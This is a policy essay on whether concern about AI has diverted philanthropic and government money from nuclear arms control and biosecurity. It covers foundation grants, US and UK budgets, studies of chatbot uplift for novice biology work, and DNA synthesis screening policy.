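Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) could have replaced the lost funding, but it raised its bar for new grants and concentrated on AI safety and biosecurity. This is the strongest case of AI crowding out nuclear work, because a single funder that cared about catastrophic risks was choosing between them. If it would otherwise have given nuclear work the $10 million a year that FTX had planned, nuclear work lost that much to AI and biosecurity, even though neither contributed to the original loss.

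The true effect of concern about AI is probably smaller. Meta's share price fell by nearly two-thirds during 2022, which shrank the fortune behind Open Philanthropy, and FTX's collapse left many groups looking for a new donor. Both would have been good reasons to set a higher standard for grants even without that concern. Open Philanthropy had paid for some research on nuclear winter, but nuclear weapons had never been one of its main programmes, so it wasn't abandoning an existing commitment.

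A shortage of money also can't explain why Coefficient Giving hasn't replaced MacArthur's funding since. MacArthur's $15 million a year is about 1.5 percent of what Coefficient expects to commit to AI in 2026, so it could replace all of it with a very small cut to its AI funding. Either it thinks nuclear projects achieve too little per dollar, or it lacks the staff to run another programme. Competition from AI could contribute to a staff shortage, since the organisation says that staff are its main constraint and AI grants take up much of their time.

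A funder could have a low opinion of nuclear projects for reasons unrelated to AI. Toma, who wanted far more money for the field, acknowledges that success usually requires governments to change policy, that progress in one of the nine nuclear-armed states is hard to sustain without progress in others, and that few politicians will admit that a campaign changed their minds. She also thinks that some funders keep weak organisations on "life-support" and that a few groups should merge or close. Persbo and Seyle argue more bluntly that the field failed to adapt as donors became more concerned with immediate needs and measurable results. Even without AI, a funder that agreed with them might have turned down nuclear work and spent the money on malaria.

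AI may therefore be part of the reason the money didn't come back, even though it isn't why the money left. The distinction matters for predicting what would help. MacArthur left for other reasons, so even if excitement about AI faded, nuclear groups would still have to persuade it or another funder that their work can succeed.

MacArthur Foundation's *Nuclear Challenges Capstone Evaluation and Learning Synthesis* (2024) followed ten core organisations through the final grants. Nearly half secured some replacement money from other donors, but most doubted that they could carry on as before. A few grantees reported that women and people of colour who had recently joined the field were the first to leave, because of poor funding and working conditions. MacArthur had spent $5.5 million of its final funding on bringing in new people, so some of that money may already have been wasted.

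### The Carnegie consortium

New money began to appear in 2025. In April, Carnegie Corporation of New York announced the Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers, a group of donors with up to $10.2 million to spend over two years. Carnegie promised up to $4 million of this, according to its announcement, *New Philanthropic Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Announced by Carnegie Corporation* (2025). The rest would come from Longview, an anonymous donor, the peacebuilding organisation PAX sapiens (where Persbo and Seyle work), and Founders Pledge, which helps entrepreneurs give to charity.

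The full $10.2 million works out at $5.1 million a year, about a third of what MacArthur used to give. Some of it may not be additional. Carnegie has funded nuclear work since 1983 and might have spent its $4 million on it anyway, and Longview was already making nuclear grants before the consortium existed. The consortium may still have brought in extra money by making it easier for newer donors to find good projects, since its members share the work of reviewing applications and each decides separately what to fund.

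The Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers received nearly 500 applications for its first round of grants. In January 2026 it chose 12 projects, about one in forty, and gave them $5.44 million, according to Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Announces First Round of Grant Awards* (2026). Longview Philanthropy's *Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund* puts the value of the promising proposals at more than $68 million, so the consortium could fund about 8 percent of the work it thought worth considering. Longview was raising money for its own fund, which gave it a reason to count more proposals as promising. Even so, the number of applications suggests that the field could still use much more money than it gets, despite the people it has lost.

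The consortium opened a second round in April 2026. Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Second Call for Proposals* (2026) raised the maximum grant from $750,000 to $1 million and gave late autumn or winter as the likely time for decisions. By then the consortium had a new member, the Global Challenges Foundation, a Swedish organisation that works on global catastrophic risks.

### Whether AI brings in nuclear money

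Nuclear funders have tried to use interest in AI to attract donors. When the Carnegie consortium launched, Carnegie's president hoped it would appeal to people worried about existential threats and emerging technologies as well as traditional peace funders. Axios' *Carnegie consortium commits $10.2 million to decipher nuke risks* mentioned space and AI in its opening sentence. The consortium's first request for proposals, Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Call for Proposals* (2025), listed emerging technologies first among five subjects, with AI as the first example.

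AI was much less prominent in the winning projects and appears in none of their 12 titles. It is one of the main subjects of at least one project. Perry World House (2026), a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, received $385,000, or 7 percent of the money, to study nuclear relations between the United States and China and the chances that the two countries will agree on how to use AI and other new technologies. Three projects on nuclear weapons and outer space together received a quarter of the money.

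Some of the other projects may involve AI without being presented as AI projects. The nonprofit Search for Common Ground, for example, is working with CulturePulse, a company that builds AI simulations of how people behave. But using AI to study nuclear crises is different from studying how AI makes them more dangerous. Other projects, such as an estimate of how much nuclear weapons material China has produced, have no obvious connection to AI.

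Carnegie has spent more on the connection in its own grants. In October 2025 it gave $3.2 million to seven projects on new technologies and nuclear risk (Carnegie Corporation of New York, *$3.2 Million in Grants to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Awarded by Carnegie Corporation*, 2025). The Arms Control Association and two partners received $500,000 for the project most clearly about AI, which is to write safety recommendations for using AI in nuclear operations.

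The same association had received $400,000 a year from MacArthur as general support, which it could spend as it chose. The new grant pays for a particular project on AI. A nuclear organisation can therefore replace some of its income by working on AI and still have less money for work on warhead numbers or the spread of weapons to new countries. Carnegie already funded nuclear work, so the grant may have changed the subject of its giving without increasing the total.

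Carnegie's interest in emerging technologies also predates the AI boom. CSIS, a think tank in Washington, received one of eight earlier Carnegie grants for research on how AI, robotics and better sensors might upset the balance between nuclear powers. Toma was already discussing Carnegie's funding of this subject in June 2022. She worried that nuclear work might displace work on emerging technologies, rather than the reverse, if the funders remaining after MacArthur's exit focused on keeping core nuclear organisations alive.

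Evidence that AI had increased the total would be a donor who started funding nuclear work because of a concern about AI. The Global Challenges Foundation mentions military uses of AI in *GCF joins Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers*, but it also mentions weapons of mass destruction, which it had worried about for years. Such donors are more likely to come through Longview, which runs funds for both dangers, gives particular attention to AI in its nuclear grants, and employs a nuclear grantmaker, Matthew Gentzel, who used to do policy research with OpenAI. A client who comes to Longview because of AI could easily end up paying for arms control as well. Longview doesn't publish each client's original interest, so outsiders can't tell how often that happens.

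## Government budgets for AI, biological and nuclear risk

A foundation's board can move money from arms control to AI in one meeting. Direct competition between the two is harder in the US government, where different legislators fund them through different bills, each with its own spending limit. Government budgets are also much larger. Private funding for nuclear issues was about $47 million a year before MacArthur left, roughly 2 percent of what Congress now gives a single nonproliferation account.

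### How Congress divides the money

The president sends Congress a budget request each year, but it is only a proposal. For programmes that need a yearly vote, the House and Senate appropriations committees divide the money among twelve subcommittees. Each subcommittee writes one bill, which cannot exceed a spending ceiling called its *allocation*. Most US spending on AI safety, nuclear risk reduction and biosecurity falls under three of the twelve subcommittees.

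| Programme | Subcommittee | What else shares the ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models | Commerce, Justice, Science | The FBI, prisons, NASA, weather forecasting, the census |
| Defense Nuclear Nonproliferation | Energy and Water | Nuclear warheads, submarine reactors, energy research, dams |
| Biodefence and pandemic preparedness | Labor, Health, Education | Medical research, schools, job training |

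An extra dollar for CAISI therefore comes first from other science, commerce and law enforcement programmes. The bill that funds them totals $81.06 billion, in line with its allocation, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027*. The White House wants to give CAISI another $17 million in 2027, about one five-thousandth of that total. The health bill has a separate allocation of $209.9 billion, according to the committee's *Explanatory Statement for Departments of Labor, Health and Human Services, and Education*.

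Raising one bill's ceiling can still lower another's, because all twelve ceilings come out of one total. Suppose Congress raised the Commerce ceiling by $17 million to pay for CAISI and took the money from the other eleven bills in proportion to their size. Those bills add up to well over $1.3 trillion, so the nonproliferation account would lose less than $30,000. Even if Congress took the whole $17 million from that account, its budget would fall by only 0.7 percent.

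Congressional leaders also often combine several spending bills late in the year and negotiate them together. For 2026, Congress passed the Commerce bill and the Energy and Water bill in a single law, so negotiators could trade one programme against another. But Congress usually negotiates defence and civilian totals separately. Nonproliferation counts as defence, while CAISI and most health preparedness count as civilian.

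The White House can trade off AI, biological and nuclear risk against one another more easily than Congress can, because one budget office reviews every agency's plans before the president sends the budget request to Congress. An administration excited about AI could request more money for AI and less for pandemics. The White House can also neglect a subject without changing any agency's budget, as it did when it cut its own biosecurity staff, which it later restored.

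Finally, an agency can make trade-offs within its own budget. Congress sets exact sums for some programmes, but it often lets officials divide a larger sum among programmes, and officials usually decide how to assign staff time.

### Where the 2027 bills stand

Congress has not finished the budget for fiscal 2027, which began on October 1, 2026. On September 1 it passed a stopgap law that funds the government until December 11 (Smith, 2026, *House Clears FY2027 CR, Now to the President*). The Senate committee published its Energy and Water and Commerce bills on November 12, and its health bill four days later. Negotiations continued that month, according to the Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*. Stopgaps generally hold programmes near the previous year's level, so CAISI is probably still running on about $11 million a year.

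Some announcements about 2027 money also concern *authorisation*, which permits spending but does not provide the money. In June, the House science committee approved a bill to establish CAISI in law and authorise funding for it, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill would make CAISI somewhat more secure, but appropriators would still decide its budget.

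The White House requested $2.39 billion for the nonproliferation account for 2027. The armed services committees of both chambers voted to authorise the full amount, but the House appropriators, who control the money, approved $2.08 billion.

### CAISI and the nuclear accounts

The table gives budgets in millions of dollars, with their value in 2025 prices in brackets. The adjustment assumes that prices rise by 2.7 percent a year in 2026 and 2027, the rate that the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Fiscal Year 2027 Defense Budget Request Briefing Book* (2026) gives for 2025.

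| | 2020 | 2024 | 2026 | 2027 request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | – | 10 (10) | 11 (11) | 28 (27) |
| Defense Nuclear Nonproliferation | 2,164 (2,692) | 2,581 (2,651) | 2,367 (2,305) | 2,390 (2,266) |
| Nuclear weapons activities | 12,457 (15,497) | 19,108 (19,624) | 20,378 (19,842) | 27,441 (26,017) |

The latest CAISI figures come from Gates and Szakal's *NIST Budget Update* (2026), and the latest nuclear figures come from the Congressional Research Service's *National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) FY2027 Budget and Policy Issues* (2026). The NNSA, part of the Department of Energy, runs both the nonproliferation and warhead programmes. The Pentagon pays for the missiles, submarines and bombers, bringing the total 2027 request for nuclear weapons to about $98 billion.

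The nonproliferation account roughly kept up with inflation from 2020 to 2024, then lost 13 percent of its value over the next two years. CAISI started as the AI Safety Institute around the beginning of that decline, so someone looking at a chart of only these two budgets could conclude that AI safety had displaced nuclear work.

CAISI's budget is far too small to explain the drop in the value of nonproliferation funding since 2024. In 2026 it is about half of 1 percent of the nonproliferation account. Congress would have had to give that account about $355 million more in 2026 for it to keep its 2024 value, and moving CAISI's whole budget there would have covered 3 percent of the shortfall.

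### Why nonproliferation lost ground

The comparison with 2020 makes nonproliferation work look worse off than it is, because about $300 million of that year's account went to construction. Most of that money paid to close down an unfinished plant in South Carolina that was meant to turn weapons plutonium into reactor fuel. By 2026, construction had fallen to $10 million. The rest of the account grew from about $1.87 billion to $2.36 billion, almost exactly as fast as prices.

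Most of the drop since 2024 came from a law Congress passed in March 2025 to fund the government for the rest of that year. The law cut nonproliferation by $185 million, from $2,581 million to $2,396 million, and raised weapons activities by the same amount, from $19,108 million to $19,293 million. One agency runs both accounts and one subcommittee oversees them. This is a clear case of one kind of nuclear spending crowding out another.

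The House bill for 2027 would continue in the same direction.

| House bill, in millions of dollars | 2026 | 2027 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons activities | 20,378 | 22,069 | +8% |
| Nonproliferation | 2,367 | 2,085 | −12% |
| Naval reactors | 2,134 | 2,394 | +12% |
| NNSA salaries and expenses | 525 | 525 | 0% |
| NNSA total | 25,404 | 27,072 | +7% |

General austerity does not explain this cut well, since the NNSA's total budget would rise 7 percent. The rest of the defence budget is growing too. The Senate's defence bill totals nearly $1.1 trillion, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans' *Defense, 2027*.

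Weapons spending is a better explanation for the nonproliferation cut, but not a complete one. The House committee also refused $5.4 billion of the White House's weapons request, so it wasn't funding warheads without limit. It gave a separate reason for the nonproliferation cut, to "reduce foreign long-term dependency on the United States". If the committee believed this, it might have made the cut even if the weapons budget had stayed flat.

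Growth in one budget also doesn't force a cut in the other. Between 2020 and 2024, funding for weapons activities rose by almost $6.7 billion and funding for nonproliferation rose by $417 million. Nonproliferation might have gained more if Congress had been less eager to fund new warheads. The two budgets moved in opposite directions only after 2024.

The White House's request would raise funding for weapons activities by 13 percent over 2026, counting as 2026 spending all of the additional $3.9 billion provided by a separate 2025 law. Leaving that money out makes the increase 35 percent, which is an overstatement because the NNSA planned to commit most of it in 2026. The law gave nothing to the nonproliferation account.

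### Inside the nonproliferation account

The White House asked for 1 percent more for nonproliferation in 2027, but it proposed large changes within that budget. These figures, in millions of dollars, come from the Department of Energy's *Defense Nuclear Nonproliferation FY 2027 Congressional Justification*.

| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 request | Change, 2026–27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing and disposing of nuclear material | 328 | 328 | 266 | −19% |
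| Securing material and stopping smuggling | 492 | 525 | 391 | −26% |
| Arms control, safeguards and export controls | 227 | 212 | 214 | +1% |
| Research and development | 778 | 809 | 819 | +1% |
| Construction | 40 | 10 | 0 | −100% |
| Counterterrorism and emergency response | 531 | 531 | 686 | +29% |
| Pensions | 0 | 1 | 14 | – |
| Leftover money from earlier years | 0 | −49 | 0 | – |
| Total | 2,396 | 2,367 | 2,390 | +1% |

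The 1 percent increase is really a small cut. The programmes could also spend $49 million left over from earlier years in 2026, but not in 2027. The 2027 request also includes $14 million for the pensions of former laboratory staff. Excluding pensions and including the leftover money, the budget falls from about $2,415 million in 2026 to $2,375 million in 2027.

The largest cut is to the programme that guards radioactive material and catches smugglers, which does much of its work abroad. The Department of Energy says that Congress gave this programme more than the White House requested for 2026 and that the extra money will pay for projects in 2027, which would make the cut partly a matter of timing.

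The department's plans make that explanation less convincing. If the dip were temporary, the budget should recover once the extra money ran out. But the department expects to request $398 million for the programme in 2028 and $423 million in 2031, well below the $492 million it received in 2025, even before adjusting for inflation. It also wants foreign partners to pay for more of the work, which sounds like a lasting change.

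Part of the cut to nuclear disposal comes from moving work into weapons production. A facility at Los Alamos that handles surplus plutonium will transfer to the office that makes *pits*, the plutonium cores of warheads. The disposal programme's budget for plutonium at Los Alamos would fall from $57.6 million to $75,000. The facility will keep operating, so the change hurts disarmament more than the laboratory. Equipment from the cancelled disposal project in South Carolina will also go to a new pit factory in that state.

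Counterterrorism gains the most, with another $154 million, while the programme against theft and smuggling loses $135 million. The new money would pay for equipment for nuclear emergency teams, training for FBI agents and renovation of an operations centre in Albuquerque. The White House seems to be moving money from securing nuclear material at its source to dealing with an attack at home, although it doesn't describe the change as a transfer.

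AI plays a small part in this shift. Funding for Nuclear Threat Science, the part of the counterterrorism programme that studies what a terrorist or hostile state could build, would grow by 35 percent, from $148 million to $200 million. Its work would include assessing whether AI models could help someone make a nuclear weapon, keeping experts on hand to test new models quickly, studying reactor designs, and running experiments on nuclear materials. The request doesn't give a separate figure for AI.

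Even so, AI could be bringing more money into this account than the $17 million the White House wants to add at CAISI. The increase for Nuclear Threat Science is $52 million, so the two would match if about a third of it were for AI. In that case, AI would complement nuclear work in the budget, but it would not help the staff who secure radioactive hospital equipment in other countries.

The department also uses AI as a tool. Its researchers plan to train models on years of nonproliferation data to spot secret weapons programmes, and to interpret signs of underground nuclear tests faster. Neither use clearly brings in extra money. The budget for detecting weapons programmes would fall by 1 percent, and the budget for detecting explosions would rise by 3 percent.

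AI-related work may have gained at the expense of arms control in one place in the account, the department's three-part arms control and export control programme. Between 2025 and 2026, funding for monitoring and verification, which supports international inspectors and develops ways to check whether countries are keeping to a treaty, fell from $118 million to $103 million. Funding for cooperation on civil nuclear power fell from $67 million to $61 million, while funding for controls on exports of sensitive technology, including AI and advanced chips, rose from $42 million to $49 million.

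The export work therefore gained $7 million while the other two parts lost $22 million, so its gain could explain at most a third of their losses. Much of the export work also concerns nuclear equipment, and protecting American AI technology from China isn't the same as making AI safe. Still, small choices like this one are a better place than CAISI to start looking for AI crowding out arms control in the federal budget.

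### Biodefence and pandemic preparedness

The health department's preparedness office received $3.7 billion for 2026, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee majority. Most of it goes to three programmes: the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA), which funds new medicines; the Strategic National Stockpile; and Project BioShield, which buys products that would have few other customers, such as anthrax treatments. The table again shows amounts in millions of dollars, with their value in 2025 prices in brackets.

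| | 2020 | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BARDA | 562 (699) | 1,015 (1,042) | 1,000 (974) |
| Project BioShield | 735 (914) | 825 (847) | 850 (828) |
| Strategic National Stockpile | 705 (877) | 980 (1,006) | 1,000 (974) |
| Total | 2,002 (2,490) | 2,820 (2,896) | 2,850 (2,775) |

After inflation, the three budgets combined have grown by 11 percent since 2020 but shrunk by 4 percent since 2024. The preparedness budget of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) did worse. It rose from about $850 million in 2020 to $938 million in 2024, but fell by about 9 percent after inflation. Most of that decline came before Congress first funded the AI Safety Institute.

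These are regular annual budgets, so they exclude the tens of billions of dollars in emergency money that Congress provided during COVID-19. Including it would add an enormous peak in 2020 and 2021, followed by a steep fall that would have happened with or without AI. The regular budgets show more clearly what legislators are willing to pay for between emergencies.

For 2027, the White House asked Congress to cut the health department's budget by 12.5 percent, according to the newsletter *Appropriations Update*. House Appropriations Committee Democrats say the House bill would cut it by 4 percent, to $111.9 billion. A department-wide figure is a poor guide to biodefence funding because the House would treat the programmes very differently.

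| House bill for 2027 | Change from 2026 |
|---|---|
| Health department | −$4.5 billion |
| CDC | −$1 billion |
| CDC programmes for readiness and emerging threats | +$184 million |
| Preparedness office | −$44 million |
| Developing and buying medicines and vaccines for emergencies | +$105 million |
| Helping hospitals prepare | −$237 million |

R&D World reports the figures for the CDC, the preparedness office and hospitals. The increase for medicines and vaccines comes from the House Appropriations Committee, which presents it as a way to strengthen biodefence and counter threats to global health.

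General austerity explains the health department's losses well. The House would cut social programmes, chronic disease prevention and HIV prevention at the same time, none of which is related to AI. Biodefence would fare better than most other health programmes. The preparedness office would lose about 1 percent of its budget while the department loses 4 percent, so its share of health spending would rise.

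The choice of which biodefence programmes to protect may matter more than total spending. The House would add money for drugs and supplies but take more than twice as much from hospitals, which have to use both in an emergency. Hospital preparedness also declined after the 2001 anthrax attacks, once the alarm had passed. Research and stockpiles appeal to legislators partly because, unlike hospital evacuation drills, they support American companies. The House committee mentions this aim when it proposes to bar the stockpile from buying Chinese supplies.

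### A trade-off inside one agency

CAISI belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a research agency in the Commerce Department. AI safety spending is more likely to displace other spending at NIST than anywhere else, because the same managers run both CAISI and laboratories that work on subjects from atomic clocks to building fires.

The White House wants to raise CAISI's budget from $11 million to $28 million in 2027 while cutting NIST's laboratory programmes from $843.9 million to $729.2 million. If the laboratory figures include CAISI, funding for the other programmes would fall by about $132 million, or 16 percent. CAISI's increase would account for $17 million of that loss, or 13 percent, and the rest would be a net cut to the laboratory budget.

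The proposed expansion of CAISI may not be taking money from NIST's laboratories, although it looks like crowding out on a small scale and some NIST scientists may well see it that way. Without the proposal, the White House might have cut the laboratories just as deeply and saved the $17 million. It also wants to end a NIST programme that helps small manufacturers, which received $175 million in 2026. An administration trying this hard to shrink the agency probably wouldn't have given the $17 million to other laboratories.

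The House bill gives the laboratories $725.4 million, slightly less than the White House requested, but restores the $175 million for manufacturers. It also adds $274.6 million for projects that individual members of Congress chose for their districts. In 2026, such projects received $663 million of NIST's budget, sixty times as much as CAISI. They are more likely than AI safety to have taken money from NIST's laboratories, although Congress might not have given NIST that money at all without the projects.

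The House Appropriations Committee Democrats' *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies* puts the House version of the Commerce bill at $80 billion, down 1.5 percent from 2026. The FBI would gain $746 million, while the National Science Foundation would lose $1.8 billion and NASA's science programmes $1.3 billion. The Democrats opposed these cuts, but their figures for NIST match the agency's own. CAISI's proposed increase is less than 1 percent of the National Science Foundation's proposed cut.

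Part of CAISI's budget also arguably belongs to biosecurity, because NIST wants the extra money partly to test whether AI systems could help people create chemical and biological threats. Counting all of CAISI's budget as AI safety would slightly overstate AI safety funding and understate biosecurity funding. The sums are tiny next to BARDA's, but a few million dollars can pay for a large part of the work in the narrower field of AI-enabled biological risk.

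### Money for building AI

The U.S. government spends far more on developing AI than on making it safe, and the two kinds of spending are easy to confuse. In July 2026, the White House promised $5 billion to promote AI in scientific research (Kovac, 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*). The money is to come from the National Science Foundation, NASA and other agencies, while total federal research funding falls in 2027.

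That $5 billion is about 180 times the budget requested for CAISI, and it is a much more plausible threat to other research. If an agency with a shrinking budget has to set aside money for AI, biologists and physicists who don't use AI will probably get less, and some of them may work on pathogens or on detecting nuclear material. Spending on AI safety would not be the cause of those losses. The plan comes from enthusiasm about AI's benefits and from competition with China, and it would probably exist even if nobody had ever warned about extinction.

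The House bill also gives $450 million to the Bureau of Industry and Security, which controls exports of sensitive technology, including the advanced chips used to train AI. That is $215 million more than in 2026, an increase almost eight times CAISI's requested budget. Supporters of chip controls sometimes describe them as a safety measure because they limit who can build the most powerful models. House Democrats give a different purpose in their summary of the bill, which is to keep American technology from hostile countries and organisations.

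Including either sum in AI safety would greatly exaggerate how much public money the field receives, since its dedicated civilian testing body costs less than many university departments. The larger sums can still affect biosecurity and nuclear work, but they are evidence of how the AI boom changes public budgets, not of whether concern for one catastrophic risk takes money from another.

### Britain's version

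British ministers face fewer barriers to moving money between these budgets. The Treasury negotiates spending limits with every department at once in a *spending review*, which usually covers several years, and Parliament almost never changes the result. In principle, the chancellor could cut pandemic preparedness to pay for AI safety in a single review.

The AI Security Institute would also be a more serious competitor than CAISI. It had about £66 million a year in 2025, roughly eight times CAISI's 2026 budget at recent exchange rates, in a country with a much smaller government. The British government's 2023 Biological Security Strategy put spending on biological security at around £1.5 billion a year, so the institute's budget is about 4 percent of that. The £1.5 billion includes protection against animal and plant diseases, and the institute's budget would be a larger percentage of the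 spending on human pandemics alone.

In practice, different departments still fund work on AI and biological risks. The science department pays for the AI Security Institute, while the health, environment and defence departments pay for most of the work on biological threats. As in the United States, the institute competes for money most directly with other kinds of science.

There is also little sign that ministers have cut one field to pay for the other. In June 2025, more than two years after they began funding AI safety on a large scale, they promised £1 billion for a new National Biosecurity Centre at Weybridge, where scientists study dangerous animal diseases. That money will pay for buildings over many years, so yearly programmes such as disease surveillance could still be squeezed. Ministers might also have promised more if they had not been funding AI safety.

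Britain's new £100 million laboratory for AI and biosecurity will make it harder to compare future spending on the two fields. Whichever field an analyst assigns it to will appear to be growing faster. It belongs in a separate category, as does a hearing that covers both subjects.

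## AI-enabled bioweapons as a link between two agendas

Britain's new laboratory is hard to assign to either AI safety or biosecurity because it works on *AI-enabled bioweapons*, which concern both fields. These are biological weapons that AI has made easier to design, produce or use. If AI makes such weapons easier to build, concern about AI is also a reason to spend more on biosecurity.

The earlier arithmetic for independent risks shows how much AI could raise the value of biosecurity work. Suppose humanity faces a 10 percent risk from AI and a 5 percent risk from pandemics, and a biosecurity project would halve the pandemic risk. The project adds 2.25 percentage points to the chance of surviving both. If AI then doubles the pandemic risk to 10 percent, the same project adds 4.5 points. A planner who learned this should move money towards biosecurity. Governments and donors may not, or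 they may spend the money on narrow biosecurity work that does little about other outbreaks.

### How much AI helps an attacker

Making and using a biological weapon takes knowledge, materials, laboratory skill and a way to release it, and very few people have all four. A chatbot could supply some of the knowledge and help a beginner correct mistakes, which used to require a trained colleague. *Biological design tools*, AI models trained on genetic or protein data, could help skilled scientists design something that current detection methods would miss. Automated laboratories might one day replace some of the manual skill.

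AI helps beginners a great deal on written biology problems. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 57 people with little or no experience of complex experiments worked on difficult problems. Those who could use several leading chatbots were about four times as accurate as those who had only the internet (95 percent confidence interval 2.6 to 6.9). The chatbot users also beat experts working without AI on three of the four question sets that experts had answered, though this comparison may favor the beginners because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. The chatbots often scored higher alone than when beginners used them. About 90 percent of participants said they had little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the companies' safeguards.

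The benefit was much smaller in a real laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 novices in the summer of 2025. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions to work through tasks that resemble making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Four of the 77 people with chatbots completed the core tasks (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 who had only the internet (6.6 percent).

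The trial had only nine successes, so the success rate with chatbots could plausibly be anywhere from a quarter of the rate without them to 2.6 times as high. Other results suggest a modest benefit. The chatbot group did better at growing cells (69 percent succeeded, against 55 percent) and finished that task about six days sooner. It also had a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 tracked steps. After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that chatbots make success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.7 to 2.6. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any chatbot.

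The two studies used chatbots of about the same age, so their results probably differ because the tasks did. One explanation is that chatbots can't teach manual skill, in which case better models will help novices less than their test scores suggest. The other is that the chatbots made too many mistakes. In the laboratory trial they often recommended the wrong genetic sequences and materials, and newer models may already avoid many of these errors. Models have improved greatly since mid-2025, so both studies probably underestimate what current ones can do.

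Some developers now compare a new model with an existing one instead of with the internet. Before releasing Beam, its developers tested whether it helped a novice plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus more than the Chinese model Kimi K3 did. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes this as a small trial without statistical significance, covering one pathogen and no laboratory work. The comparison makes sense for a company that wants to know whether its release adds danger, but it can hide a gradual increase. If each new model helps 10 percent more than the last, every developer can call the added risk small, even though the help a model gives will almost double after seven releases.

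There is less evidence about how much AI helps experts. Zhang and colleagues cite a test in which the best model outscored 94 percent of expert virologists at solving laboratory problems. This suggests experts could learn from the model, but the test didn't measure how much. In August 2026, *Science* published work in which researchers used AI to engineer new viruses that infect bacteria, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump aims to rebuild defenses against bioweapons as AI fears rise* (2026), a reprint of a Washington Post report from August 17. So AI can already help skilled teams make new viruses, but the work doesn't show how far they would have got without it.

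Specialists also disagree about which obstacles matter most. An article summarised by CGSR (2026), a research centre at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, argues that fears of a near-term biological arms race are overstated. According to the article, AI can lower some barriers, but the biggest practical obstacles are real-world testing and delivery. The research organisation RAND, by contrast, concluded that attackers have a significant advantage because they can try repeatedly, while defenders must deal with every attempt. Both could be right, because a weapon that is very hard to make and use may still become a serious danger if AI greatly increases the number of people who can attempt it.

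### From AI safety tests to DNA screening

AI companies first responded by testing and restricting their own products. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4 gave novices notable help in trials about acquiring biological weapons, which contributed to its decision to release the model under stricter safeguards in 2025. That summer, OpenAI judged that its models were close to its threshold for "high" capability in biology, the level at which they would significantly increase existing risks of severe harm. Both companies block many questions about risky research and reserve some capable systems for trusted users.

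These safeguards apply only to models from companies that adopt them. OpenAI said in July 2026 that leading Chinese models, which anyone can download, lacked similar protections. Strict safeguards also hinder legitimate scientists, and in August Anthropic loosened the biological restrictions on its most powerful model after researchers complained.

A second line of defence restricts access to materials. CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* identifies AI model safeguards and oversight of DNA synthesis as two critical points for policy. Many laboratories order synthetic DNA from specialist companies. In *synthesis screening*, these companies check each order for sequences linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins, and check who the customer is. Screening can stop a dangerous order whether the buyer got the information from a chatbot, a textbook or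 a colleague. But AI can make screening harder. In October 2025, Microsoft researchers reported that screening software had missed AI-designed versions of known toxins, and that they had patched the gaps.

President Biden took up screening in an order about AI, but its progress since then has depended on several other concerns too.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| October 2023 | President Biden's executive order on AI calls for a screening framework |
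| April 2024 | The White House publishes the framework |
| January 2025 | President Trump revokes Biden's AI order |
| May 2025 | Trump's order on biological research tells agencies to revise or replace the framework |
| July 2025 | Trump's AI Action Plan supports enforced screening |
| August 2025 | The deadline for a new framework passes |
| June 2026 | AI executives and scientists ask Congress to make screening mandatory |
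| November 5, 2026 | The White House issues the replacement |
| October 2027 | The new rules take full effect |

The White House's *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024) presents screening as a way to limit the misuse of "AI-enabled biotechnologies". It required federally funded life sciences researchers to buy DNA from suppliers that screened, and suppliers mostly attested to their own compliance, according to the *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* from ASPR, the health department's preparedness office.

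The connection with AI became a disadvantage when Trump succeeded Biden. Trump revoked Biden's AI order on his first day in office, and in May 2025 he included screening in an order with a different main purpose. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Achieves Improved Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025) emphasises protection from dangerous *gain-of-function* research, which gives a pathogen new properties, such as spreading more easily. Interest in that subject came mainly from the dispute over whether COVID-19 escaped from a laboratory.

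The AI Action Plan put screening back on the AI agenda two months later. It proposed an enforced requirement, rather than voluntary promises, that every institution with federal research funding use suppliers that screen orders and verify customers. The same month, Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that works mainly on AI policy, pressed the White House to act in its *Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025). This is a small but clear example of an AI group using its own staff time to work on biosecurity policy. The administration still missed its August deadline by 15 months.

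### The appeal to Congress and the November policy

In June 2026, executives from Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic joined calls for Congress to require nationwide screening (Williams, 2026, *Tech Leaders Say AI-Created Bioweapons Are Getting Too Easy To Make*). One proposal, the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, would make companies that sell synthetic genetic material screen customers and orders, and keep records for investigators.

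An article on HEAL Security's website about the open letter calls screening a rare point of consensus, supported by both AI sceptics and heads of AI companies. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, attributes the political momentum to national security concerns in both parties, industry support and recent biosecurity incidents. AI companies also have a self-interested reason to support screening, since DNA suppliers would bear most of the cost. Their support is therefore weaker evidence of concern about biological weapons than support for costly rules on their own models would be.

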